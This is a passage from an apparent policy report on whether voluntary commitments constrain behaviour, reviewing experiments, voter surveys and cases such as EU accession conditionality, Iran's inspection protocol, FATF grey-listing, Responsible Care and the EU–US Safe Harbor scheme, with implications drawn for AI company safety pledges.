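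At least nine in ten production choices were within the pledged limit, but production didn't fall. The average pledge allowed members to produce more than people produced with no agreement. Downs and colleagues suspected something like this when they wrote about orchestras that switch to easier pieces, but they had no control group to prove it. The penalties improved compliance, which was already high, but players could avoid them by pledging little or not joining. Peer evaluation, if anything, made the pledges less ambitious. Players gave fewer points to those who produced more, but losing points didn't lead anyone to produce less.

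The experiment also shows that comparing signers with non-signers can make agreements look effective when they have not reduced total production. Groups with agreements produced as much as groups without them. Yet within the groups that had agreements, players who joined produced less than those who stayed out, even after adjusting for how much each had produced in the first three rounds. Either the joiners would have held back anyway, or the outsiders produced more in response.

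Del Ponte and colleagues cite earlier experiments with similar results. In several, non-binding pledges failed to raise contributions, and in others, players' disapproval raised them for a while before the effect faded. Free conversation has worked better than formal pledges, which may matter for companies whose staff talk to one another.

### One promise for everyone

The wording of a promise may matter as much as whether it is binding. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) had groups of four negotiate how much to invest in a shared project. The members differed in wealth and in how much they stood to gain. Under the individual design, each member chose their own commitment. Under the tailored design, the group had to agree unanimously on a separate figure for each member. Under the uniform design, each member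 proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all who had joined the talks.

The software enforced the commitments in one set of sessions, with 212 participants, but not in another, with 152. The table shows average investment, including by people who stayed out of the talks, as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

| Design | Promised, not enforced | Invested, not enforced | Promised, enforced | Invested, enforced |
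|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 65 | 34 | 40 | 45 |
| Tailored | 25 | 34 | 33 | 48 |
| Uniform | 78 | 52 | 73 | 83 |

Supporters of soft law argue that parties will promise more if a court cannot enforce their promises. In the individual design, participants did commit to more when their pledges were non-binding, 65 percent compared with 40 percent under binding pledges. But they invested less, 34 percent compared with 45 percent under binding pledges.

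The uniform design did best with or without enforcement. Its unenforced version drew more investment than the enforced versions of the other two. Under the lowest-proposal rule, a member who proposes a high figure can't end up committed to more than everyone else. Whoever made the lowest proposal can also raise the whole group's commitment by raising their own. Tailored deals mostly failed because the members couldn't agree on the list. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four members identical, the tailored design did as well as the uniform one, though they tested this only with enforcement.

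Del Ponte and colleagues point out that every group negotiated, so there is no baseline for comparison. The 34 percent might be what people would have invested anyway, and we can't tell how much of the 52 percent the promise caused. The uniform rule also lets the least willing party set the terms for everyone. For that reason, Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that governments start with a club of willing countries. A common minimum for AI companies, such as a fixed period of outside testing before release, would have the same problem. Frontier safety frameworks are closer to the individual design.

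### Does voluntary action weaken the demand for a law?

None of these games includes a legislature, so they can't test the critics' claim that pledges forestall laws. Survey experiments come closer to testing it. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked American voters, environmental activists and government officials whether they supported strict new rules, then asked again after describing voluntary action by companies.

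The rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, covered six environmental issues. The voluntary programmes varied in whether all or only half of the companies in the industry took part, and in how demanding the programme was. For packaging, the companies would use at least 70 percent recycled plastic in the demanding version and 30 percent in the modest one. *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) lists samples of 1,708 members of the public, 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, 1,722 signers of a climate petition, and two groups of 923 and 608 officials.

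When every company took part, support for regulation among the Audubon group fell by about 20 points on a 100-point scale after a demanding programme and by 13 to 16 after a modest one. When half took part, it fell by 3 points at most. Support among the first group of officials fell less, by 11 or 12 points after a demanding programme and 7 to 10 after a modest one when all companies joined, and almost not at all when half did. Voters also reacted more to the number of companies than to how demanding the programme was, which made little difference to them.

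The second group of officials heard about more levels of participation:

| Companies taking part | Change in the share of officials who supported regulation |
|---|---|
| 50% | −2 points |
| 55% | +1 |
| 75% | −3 |
| 95% | −6 |
| 100% | −11 |

Adding the last 5 percent of companies nearly doubled the effect. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's 2017 draft reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. The published version more cautiously reports that the effects were strongest when all companies joined. That fits these figures better, because the effect seems to grow gradually as more companies join and then jump when the last ones do.

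Across the six issues, modest action by every company reduced activists' support for a law several times as much as demanding action by half of them. Respondents may have judged that less of the problem remained, which would fit the model by Maxwell and colleagues, in which consumers stop campaigning because a law would add too little. But that doesn't explain why the number of companies mattered so much. If half the companies whose wind farms kill birds cut deaths by 60 percent, total deaths fall by about 30 percent, assuming the companies are of similar size, whereas a 25 percent cut by all of them reduces the total by only 25 percent. Some respondents may have reasoned that a law is still needed while half the industry refuses to act. The finding implies that an industry that wants to avoid a law should persuade every company to join, even if that means asking less of each.

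Malhotra (2019) reaches much the same conclusion, writing that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". In the team's simulations, supporters of regulation won 68 percent of the time without voluntary action, 16 percent with a modest industry-wide programme and 4 percent with a demanding one. These figures depend on how the simulation turns opinions into political outcomes, so they are weaker evidence than the survey answers.

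Two other studies found that corporate action can have the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found that news of companies changing their practices could raise public support for a law requiring the same practices, though the effect depended on people's politics. Dana and Nadler suggest that such news can lead people to think the issue needs regulation. The companies may want this result, since a firm that already meets a costly standard gains if a law imposes the same cost on its rivals.

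The results probably don't conflict, because the questions differed. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary action, such as a ban on plastic packaging after companies had agreed to recycle more. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies were already doing. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* gives the example of a restaurant chain announcing that it will stop buying eggs from caged hens. Such an announcement may suggest that cage-free eggs are affordable while leaving other buyers free to keep buying eggs from caged hens. If so, AI companies that publish their safety tests could increase support for a law requiring such tests and reduce support for a law limiting the models themselves.

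No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether voluntary AI safety commitments weaken demand for stricter laws, among either the public or officials. If the environmental results carry over, the White House accord of September 2026 should weaken that demand, because most of the leading American developers signed it. A pledge that a prominent developer refused to sign should weaken it less.

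### A few large companies that meet again and again

AI developers know who their rivals are and expect to deal with them for years, unlike most of the players in these games. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups played once for money, and the participants in Auckland and Munich changed partners after every round. Repetition should make pledges easier to keep, as in Downs and colleagues' tariff model. But Del Ponte and colleagues kept each group of three players together for all 18 rounds, and the players' production still rose gradually.

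Pledges were also easier to check in the laboratory than they are likely to be in the AI industry. Players pledged and contributed in the same units, and they could see exactly what everyone had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg note that countries' climate pledges came in several different units, which made them hard to compare. Safety work is harder still to measure. A company can run many tests and learn little from them, and outsiders may never see the results.

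The games also left out most of the pressures on a real company. A student who breaks a pledge doesn't face resignations, a hostile press or a legislature that might pass a law in response. The weak results are therefore best read as evidence about pledges made when no law is expected. They don't rule out that the same pledge would work better with a bill pending.

The surveys have a different weakness because they record first reactions to a hypothetical programme. Respondents heard no reports of a company breaking its word and no campaigners calling the programme a sham. Fewer than one in ten of the officials invited completed the survey. More than three-quarters of those who did worked in local government, and few were in a position to pass a national law. A member of Congress deciding on an AI bill would also hear from party leaders, donors and the companies.

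## States given partner status short of membership: the record outside AI

International organisations and their partner states choose each other, so researchers have to estimate what a state would have done if it had received no offer.

### Does a commitment constrain a state or only screen it?

The best-known dispute over this problem concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A state that joins the IMF may keep some restrictions on payments for imports and other everyday transactions with foreigners, under a transitional arrangement with no deadline. Alternatively, it may accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty and promise not to use them. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that states that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments less than states that had not.

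Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states complied because they had signed the treaty or because of the conditions that had led them to sign. A regression can easily control for conditions such as economic growth, but a finance minister's determination to open the economy is hard to measure and makes a state more likely both to sign and to comply. Von Stein therefore modelled signing and compliance together, allowing for unmeasured causes they might share, and found that little of the treaty's apparent effect remained.

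Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening doesn't disprove constraint. They also objected that von Stein's method needs strong assumptions about how the unmeasured causes are distributed. They matched each signer with non-signers that had similar measured characteristics, and found an effect close to the one Simmons had first reported. But matching can't account for the minister's determination either, unless it shows up in a measured variable.

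Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, distinguishes burdens that a state must bear before it joins, which screen out the insincere, from those it would bear for a violation, which constrain states that have joined. Simmons calls the statistical corrections for selection "highly imperfect". Hafner-Burton, Victor and Lupu (2012), in *Political Science Research on International Law*, add that some of the most effective legal institutions have very low formal compliance.

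A technical correction won't settle the question for a handful of partner states if it can't do so for a single clause about payments. More useful evidence comes from cases where the offer changed but the state stayed much the same.

### Candidates for the European Union

In the 1990s Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania all wanted to join the European Union, and all had large minorities whose rights were in dispute. Independence left some 700,000 Russian speakers in Latvia without citizenship of any state. Three European organisations pressed the four governments for more generous laws. The EU and the Council of Europe could refuse them entry. The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), whose High Commissioner on National Minorities did much of the persuading, could not withhold membership because all four states already belonged to it.

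Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, divided the four countries' minority legislation from 1991 to 1999 into 64 cases by issue and government, and interviewed 76 people involved. Of the 20 cases where no organisation intervened, 4 ended in a law that at least partly met international standards, compared with 23 of the 44 where one did. Persuasion alone did hardly better than no intervention, with only two cases, or 8 percent, producing a fully compatible law. When the organisations also made entry depend on the law, almost three-quarters of cases produced one.

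Kelley used a regression to control for domestic opposition. When that opposition was strong, the estimated chance of a compatible law was 3 percent with persuasion alone and 57 percent with membership at stake.

The organisations could have produced this gap by reserving their conditions for easy cases. Kelley's data make that less likely, since the organisations intervened more often where opposition was strong. The sequence of events in Latvia and Estonia is stronger evidence against it. For years the OSCE urged both countries to let stateless children become citizens, and neither did. Once the EU took up the demand, both parliaments passed the change. An Estonian member of parliament told Kelley that she had changed her vote because of the link to EU membership. By contrast, some politicians were polite to the OSCE's High Commissioner in meetings and mocked the suggestions afterwards.

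Persuasion still helped shape what the laws contained. The EU rarely dictated the wording, and governments that acted to please the EU often took the substance from the OSCE. Since the organisations never set conditions without also trying persuasion, nobody knows how well conditions would work alone. Kelley mainly measured legislation, so the figures are weaker evidence of how officials treated Russian speakers or Hungarians once the laws had passed.

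Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, compared three explanations for why governments adopt EU rules: they want the reward, they come to believe that the rules are right, or they look abroad for solutions to problems at home. If governments act for the reward, adoption should depend on its size, how soon it comes, how clear the conditions are, whether governments believe both the promise of entry and the threat of refusal, and how much the people in power would lose from the change.

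The reward of EU membership explained most of the findings. Candidates adopted the EU's technical rules unevenly in the early 1990s and much more thoroughly once entry was a real prospect. Democratic conditions were different because meeting them could put some leaders out of office. Slovakia's prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, had little reason to seek EU membership if fair political competition would remove him first. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of its first group of entry talks with the former communist states. Mečiar lost power the next year, and the new government caught up in time to join in 2004.

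Countries that had respected democratic norms from the start of the 1990s would probably have continued to do so without the EU, so their good record is not evidence that the policy worked. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, claims only that the prospect of joining the EU or NATO was necessary for lasting compliance in countries that had been violating those norms.

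A promised reward has to stay believable to encourage reform. Turkey abolished the death penalty and passed a series of other reforms between 2002 and 2004, when the reward was the start of EU entry talks. In 2006 the EU froze part of the talks, and leaders in France and Germany made clear they didn't want Turkey as a member. Reform slowed and was later reversed, partly for domestic political reasons.

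The reward also has to be revocable. Hungary met the EU's democratic conditions before it joined in 2004. After 2010 its government tightened its hold on the courts and the media. The EU could no longer refuse Hungary entry, and it did not freeze large sums of funding over such concerns until 2022.

### Neighbours with no offer of membership

In 2004 the EU began offering its other neighbours, from Morocco to Ukraine, closer ties without the prospect of joining. Under the European Neighbourhood Policy, a partner agreed a non-binding action plan of reforms with the EU, which offered aid, trade and greater access to its market. Romano Prodi, then president of the European Commission, had described the idea as sharing everything except the EU's institutions.

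Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008), in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood*, used data from 1988 to 2004 on 36 countries in eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean, controlling for economic development and cross-border contacts. They found that offering membership in return for reform had a strong effect on democracy, while partnership and cooperation without that offer had no reliable effect. The data end in the year the neighbourhood policy began, so the results apply to the looser agreements that preceded it. The EU may also have offered membership to the countries it expected to do well, and controlling for economic development would remove only part of that bias.

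The EU's neighbours did pass unpopular laws for rewards smaller than membership, provided that the reward was definite. The EU promised Moldova visa-free travel if it completed a list of reforms, including a law against discrimination. The Orthodox Church opposed the law because it covered sexual orientation, but parliament passed it in 2012, and Moldovans have travelled without visas since 2014. Ukraine's parliament voted down a similar change to the labour code in 2015, then passed it that year under the same incentive. Visa-free travel is worth far less than membership, but voters know what it is, and both sides could tell when Moldova had met the conditions.

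### India, China and the missile guidelines

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a group of 35 states with common guidelines on exporting missiles and the technology to make them. The guidelines are not legally binding. Under the strictest of them, members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Any other state can become an adherent by declaring that it will follow the guidelines, but adherents take no part in the members' decisions.

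American law also gives governments a reason to apply the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, even if they don't join it. The United States can cut foreign companies off from American contracts and export licences if they trade in missile technology, but it largely exempts sales approved by a government that belongs to the regime or has agreed with Washington to apply the same rules.

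India promised in July 2005 to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, during the negotiations with the United States that opened the way to civilian nuclear trade. It passed a law on sensitive exports that year and declared its adherence to the guidelines in 2008. President Obama backed its membership in 2010, and India applied in 2015. Italy reportedly held up the decision during a dispute over two Italian marines accused of killing Indian fishermen. India joined in June 2016.

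Membership brought India a longer-range missile, even though the group was set up to stop the spread of long-range missiles. Russia, itself a member, had kept the range of BrahMos, a cruise missile it builds with India, just below 300 kilometres. Within a year of India's entry, the two countries had tested a version that flies farther.

In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over missile sales to Pakistan. China pledged in early 1992 to observe the guidelines, and the sanctions ended. In August 1993 Washington concluded that China had sent Pakistan parts for the M-11 missile and imposed new sanctions, which ended after China made a more precise promise in October 1994. China made a third promise in November 2000, and the United States imposed sanctions again in September 2001.

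In 2002 China issued export regulations with a list of controlled items close to that of the Missile Technology Control Regime. China applied to join the regime in 2004. Members decide by consensus, and the United States objected that Chinese companies were still selling missile technology. China is still not a member, and in September 2024 the United States was still imposing sanctions on Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's missile programme.

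India and China differed in too many ways to show whether adherence works for a state that wants to join the regime and has a fair chance of admission. India had exported hardly any missile technology before 2005, so it had to change very little to follow the guidelines, whereas China had a customer and close ally in Pakistan. The United States also wanted a stronger India as a counterweight to China, and would probably have helped it join even with a weaker record. With only two countries, no statistical method can separate the effect of adherence from these differences.

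Comparing China with itself over time is more informative. In the 1990s it made promises when Washington had a penalty to lift, and sales to Pakistan continued after Washington lifted it. A firm in the worked example of the formal models would do the same if it got its benefit on signing and expected to lose little from a breach. The 2002 regulations fit this account less well, because China kept them after the regime refused it membership. They may have begun as a bid for membership, or Beijing may have wanted more control over what Chinese companies sold.

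### Iran's trial of the inspection protocol

Iran's case concerns a treaty it applied before ratification, rather than a seat in an organisation. Of the cases in this record, it comes closest to a state switching a commitment on and off.

Iran has long had a binding agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the nuclear material that Iran declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq discovered how much a state could hide outside its declared programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the workshops that make centrifuges for enriching uranium. It must also let inspectors into undeclared sites, usually at 24 hours' notice.

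In October 2003, after the exposure of enrichment work it had concealed for 18 years, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to sign the Additional Protocol to its nuclear safeguards agreement and to act as if the protocol were already in force. In return, the Europeans would try to keep the matter away from the UN Security Council, and they raised the prospect of easier access to technology. Over the next two years, inspectors visited centrifuge workshops and other places they could not have visited under the safeguards agreement alone. They still complained that they needed documents and interviews that even the protocol didn't cover. On 4 February 2006, the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, and within two days Iran gave notice that it would stop applying the protocol.

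The 2015 nuclear deal repeated the arrangement with a larger reward. From January 2016 Iran applied the protocol provisionally, and the other parties lifted sanctions on its oil and banks. Iran also agreed to seek ratification by October 2023. In 2019 inspectors used the protocol to take samples at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, and found particles of processed uranium where Iran had declared no nuclear material. In January 2020 they asked to visit two more sites. Iran refused until August, and samples from both sites also contained uranium.

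The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits on enrichment in 2019, but it went on applying the Additional Protocol for almost three years after losing most of the sanctions relief. It may have hoped that a new American president would return to the deal, and accepting inspections was a smaller concession than halting enrichment. In December 2020 Iran's parliament ordered the government to stop applying the protocol unless sanctions on oil and banking ended within two months. On 23 February 2021 inspectors lost the access that the protocol gave them. Some cameras kept running until Iran removed them in June 2022, but Iran held the recordings. The IAEA has since said that it can no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made.

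The inspectors gained a good deal from a promise that Iran could drop in days, and they kept what they had found after Iran dropped it. This gain is easier than most to attribute to the protocol, because the same inspectors dealt with the same state with and without it. But both times Iran applied the protocol, it had just decided to seek a settlement, and some of the openness may have come from that decision.

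Ratification would have made leaving harder in law but might not have made much difference in practice. In 2007 Iran suspended a rule about early notice of new nuclear facilities, although the IAEA holds that no state can do so on its own. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation under the binding agreement as well.

### Non-binding standards with a public list

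The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes recommendations, which have no legal force, on how to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, two of which are regional organisations. Most other countries belong only to one of nine regional bodies, which are associate members of the FATF, and have promised to follow recommendations that they had little part in writing.

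Under its present system, which dates from 2010, the FATF publishes the names of countries that fall short of its standards. The "grey list" is for countries that have agreed to fix their faults. A much shorter "blacklist" contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in October 2026. Being on the grey list carries no formal penalty. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that a listing doesn't by itself oblige American banks to apply extra checks to every customer with a link to the country. The banks decide how much risk to accept.

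Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that this is enough. Banks move money away from listed countries, and governments change their laws to get it back. In a later talk on the book that grew out of this research, Morse said the number of countries with strong laws against terrorist financing rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 six years later. Five years on, about 25 percent of unlisted countries had adopted such a law, compared with nearly all listed ones. Listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one.

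The FATF's selection of countries would be expected to work against this result. None of the countries it later listed had a strong law in 2009, while about a fifth of the others did. Germany and Brazil, which it never listed, took longer than some listed countries. However, the FATF picked countries because of their gaps and told each one what to fix, so the attention and advice may have helped even without pressure from banks. Morse's best evidence for that pressure is that the countries to which cross-border banking mattered most changed their laws fastest.

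It is less certain whether banks punish listed countries. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), economists at the Inter-American Development Bank, review earlier studies that disagree, partly because the results depend on which countries are sampled. Many of those studies used annual data, which can't distinguish a reaction to the listing from a reaction to the long evaluation before it. Their paper, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, uses more frequent data and looks for a change when the listing is published. It estimates that grey-listing cuts inflows of money by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, with smaller and less certain effects on outflows. The losses are concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

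A country recovers only 40 to 70 percent of the loss when it leaves the list. If listing costs it 2 percent of quarterly GDP, it would recover 0.8 to 1.4 percent by reforming. That gives a government more reason to avoid being listed than to reform afterward. Some of the cost also falls on people who made no promise, because banks have withdrawn from poor countries where their business was never very profitable.

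A more serious objection is that governments pass the laws but don't apply them. The FATF itself complains of a "tick box" approach, and its figures support the objection. *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (FATF, 2022) rated 76 percent of countries satisfactory on laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But of the 120 countries assessed, 97 percent did poorly or only moderately at preventing laundering through banks and other businesses, and only 10 percent supervised those businesses effectively. About half had adequate rules for identifying a company's real owners, but only 9 percent were applying them.

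The problem persists. In late October 2026 the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list for completing their action plans. The FATF's president said at the same time that 84 percent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

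Full members do better than partners on some measures. The FATF rates more than 80 percent of them as understanding and responding to their risks well, compared with 19 percent of countries that belong only to a regional body. Membership itself may explain little of this gap, because the FATF admits countries with large economies and important banks, and these countries have more money to spend on supervision.

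It is also unclear how much terrorism or money laundering the laws prevent. Morse found fewer and less deadly attacks in countries that had adopted comprehensive laws, but pointed out that a government worried enough to pass such a law is probably taking other measures against terrorism. There is hardly any good data on money laundering. The FATF case does show that a text without legal force can quickly lead to binding rules, in this case in the laws of well over a hundred countries.

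### Where partner status worked

States made changes they were reluctant to make when they could gain something valuable that they didn't yet have. The OSCE had already admitted the four governments in Kelley's study, so it could only try to persuade them. An observer's seat, such as Cameroon and Ghana hold in the committee for the Council of Europe's AI convention, offers little that would lead a state to change its laws.

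The successful demands were also specific, and outsiders could check whether the government had met them. Moldova, for example, had to pass a particular law, and Iran had to allow access to a particular site. However, governments often did little beyond what outsiders checked. When the FATF mainly assessed whether countries had the right laws, countries passed them. From 2013 it also rated how well the laws worked, and most countries did badly.

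For an offer to work, the organisation or government making it had to be able to deliver the benefits and to withdraw them later. Turkey lost faith that the EU could deliver, and Hungary no longer had to fear that the benefits would be withdrawn. Even a good offer did little where compliance threatened a leader's hold on power, as it did for Mečiar in Slovakia. The same threat may partly explain why the EU's looser partnerships had so little effect on democracy around the Mediterranean.

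None of these cases shows how much each condition contributes, because the conditions usually occurred together. EU membership was valuable, came with detailed demands, and remained in doubt until the day of entry. The most useful exception is visa-free travel, a much smaller reward with equally clear terms, which was still enough to get a contested law through parliament in Moldova and Ukraine.

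## Firms in voluntary programmes: the record outside AI

Researchers can study hundreds of companies, but a few dozen partner states at most. American law also requires factories and power plants to report much of their pollution, whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary programme, so researchers can compare the reported pollution of members and non-members.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

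In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent by 1990. The industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it.

The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed themselves each year, no outsider had to check the results, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

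King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each plant's releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared the total with that expected for a plant of the same size in the same line of business.

The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that didn't, and they polluted more than was typical for their line of business. Heavy polluters usually improve faster because they still have cheap improvements to make, so a simple comparison of members and non-members would have overstated the programme's effect. After adjusting for how much each firm polluted at the start, King and Lenox found that members improved no faster than non-members and probably more slowly.

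They also compared the years before and after the launch. The yearly rate of improvement in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. Subtracting the non-members' change from the members' change, as in the example of firms B and C, gives the programme a score of about minus 9.

Members' slower improvement doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. Campaigners may have turned their attention to the firms that stayed out, or members may have measured their emissions more carefully. When King and Lenox compared each firm's record as a member only with its own record as a non-member, the slower improvement relative to its sector could have been due to chance. But that test relied on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

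The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a member could truthfully report large improvements. A scorecard covering only members would have made the programme look successful.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found more mixed results. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that members' plants released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants outside the programme. In a companion paper the same year, however, they estimated that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. The results probably differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If so, voluntary AI programmes may do more to reduce failures that embarrass the developer than risks that fall mainly on other people.

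### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge

In 1993 President Clinton promised to return American greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration looked into tradable emission permits. Electric utilities were among the largest emitters. Their trade associations agreed with the Department of Energy on a voluntary programme, the Climate Challenge, in which each utility chose its own commitment for 2000 and reported on it every year. A utility could leave at any time without penalty. The department said openly that a successful voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary. It also suggested that a future law might give utilities credit for cuts they had already recorded, which gave even utilities that expected a law a reason to join.

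Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. Of these, 62 joined a voluntary programme at a ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never did. Early joiners faced more political pressure in their states, were more prominent there and had spent more on air pollution controls. Late joiners had spent less on such controls than even the utilities that never joined. By the time they joined, staying out was becoming embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group listed Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

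To deal with the selection effect, Delmas and Montes-Sancho first used characteristics such as size and political pressure to predict whether each utility would join early, join late or stay out. They then used those predictions, instead of the utilities' actual decisions, to explain carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Like von Stein's model of treaties, this method is meant to allow for unmeasured motives. It works only if some of the characteristics that predict joining affect emissions only through joining, and political pressure might well affect emissions in other ways.

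Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that participants as a whole did no better than non-participants, with a relative fall in emissions of 1.6 percent. Early joiners had significantly lower emissions, with a relative fall of 14.1 percent, but late joiners did no better than non-participants.

The result for early joiners needs some caution. In the accompanying example, a utility's emissions fall 70 percent, from 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000, so the 14.1 percent appears to be an average per year. A cut that large in so short a time is hard to believe for utilities that made most of their electricity from fossil fuels. The equation also doesn't adjust for each utility's emissions before the programme, so some of the gap may predate the pledge. The finding of no overall effect has more support, since an earlier study of 50 large utilities also found no significant difference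 between participants and others from 1995 to 1997.

The utilities hoped to avoid a law, and Congress did not pass one. But in 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Limits on power plants would probably have failed in Congress even without the Climate Challenge.

### The German declaration and the energy tax

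In Germany, by contrast, the government openly linked a voluntary promise to a binding measure. In 1995 the main industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent from their 1990 level by 2005. The government signalled in return that it would not introduce an energy tax. Böhringer and Rutherford write that voluntary agreements led several industrialised countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes.

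The tax came anyway, though later and in a weaker form. The Social Democrats and Greens came to power in the 1998 election and introduced an ecological tax reform in April 1999. At first, manufacturers paid only a fifth of the normal rates on most of their energy. The declaration probably delayed the tax by a few years. Its influence on the discount is less clear, because governments that tax energy often spare manufacturers who compete with foreign firms.

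The promised cut was easier to achieve than it looks because it applied to emissions or energy use per unit of output. A factory that emitted 20 percent less per tonne of product and produced 25 percent more would emit as much as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The 1990 baseline also helped. Germany reunified that year, and over the next few years many of the east's inefficient plants closed or modernised, so industry had already made a good part of the cut by the time it promised it.

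By 2000 the associations were ahead of schedule, and they promised a larger cut of 28 percent by 2005. An independent research institute monitored their progress, so the reported figures are probably sound. But the institute could confirm that emissions per tonne fell without knowing how far they would have fallen anyway. Compliance was therefore good, but there is little evidence that the declaration caused much of the improvement. In return for the declaration, the government put off a tax that would have given every firm a reason to use less energy.

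A government also has to be able to keep its side of such a bargain. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, which compares cases in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, concludes that firms and regulators carry out these agreements when the regulator can credibly commit to them. That is harder where power is divided, as in the United States, where an agency can't promise an industry that Congress, the courts and the states will all leave it alone.

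### Safe Harbor: market access for a signature

Unlike these programmes, the EU–US Safe Harbor gave its members access to a market, which makes it the closest precedent for AI codes that make it easier to sell in Europe.

A 1995 European directive restricted the transfer of personal data to countries that did not protect it adequately. The United States had no general privacy law, so American companies risked losing access to their European customers' and employees' records. *EU Assesses Adequacy of US Safe Harbor Privacy Compliance* describes the solution that the European Commission accepted in July 2000. A company could receive European data if it certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed a set of privacy principles, and it had to renew this self-certification every year.

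According to the American government's *Safe Harbor Overview*, the enforcement principle, one of the seven, required that people with a complaint have an independent, readily available and affordable way to pursue it. In *The US Safe Harbor*, a study for the consulting firm Galexia, Connolly (2008) checked every entry on the official list on 17 October 2008 against the basic requirements of that principle.

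| Requirement, applied in turn | Entries left |
|---|---|
| On the official list | 1,597 |
| A current member that handles European data, counted once | 1,109 |
| No broken or missing privacy policy, and the policy mentions Safe Harbor | 925 |
| The policy names a body to handle complaints | 646 |
| That body is affordable | 539 |
| Claims to belong to complaint and privacy schemes are true | 505 |
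| Anyone can read the policy without a password or a request | 354 |
| No unauthorised seals or false claims of official certification | 348 |

Fewer than a third of current members passed, and only 54 of those covered all kinds of personal data. Many had named the American Arbitration Association to handle complaints. It charged a $950 fee plus at least $120 an hour for a minimum of four hours, so a complaint about a misused email address could cost $1,430 or more. A further 206 organisations falsely claimed on their websites to be members.

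The count measures paperwork, and a company with a poor policy could still have handled data carefully. The count may also be too strict in places, since some companies that didn't publish their policy may have transferred only employees' data and shown the policy to their staff. But the scheme depended on published promises, because they gave the American authorities something to enforce.

The EU had known about these problems for years. It had criticised missing policies and poor complaint procedures in its 2002 and 2004 reviews, and in 2004 fewer than half of the organisations had policies that reflected all seven principles. The companies still went on receiving data, as the worked example in the section on formal models would predict for a scheme that gives its benefit on signing and seldom withdraws it.

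Enforcement began late, in 2009, when the US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that break their public promises, brought cases against six small companies for falsely claiming Safe Harbor membership. It imposed no real penalty. It later included Safe Harbor complaints in cases against Google, Facebook and MySpace. Connolly (2013), in *EU/US Safe Harbor*, told the European Parliament that the number of false claims had risen to 427. The scheme had also grown, and the share of false claims fell only slightly, from about one in six in 2008 to one in seven.

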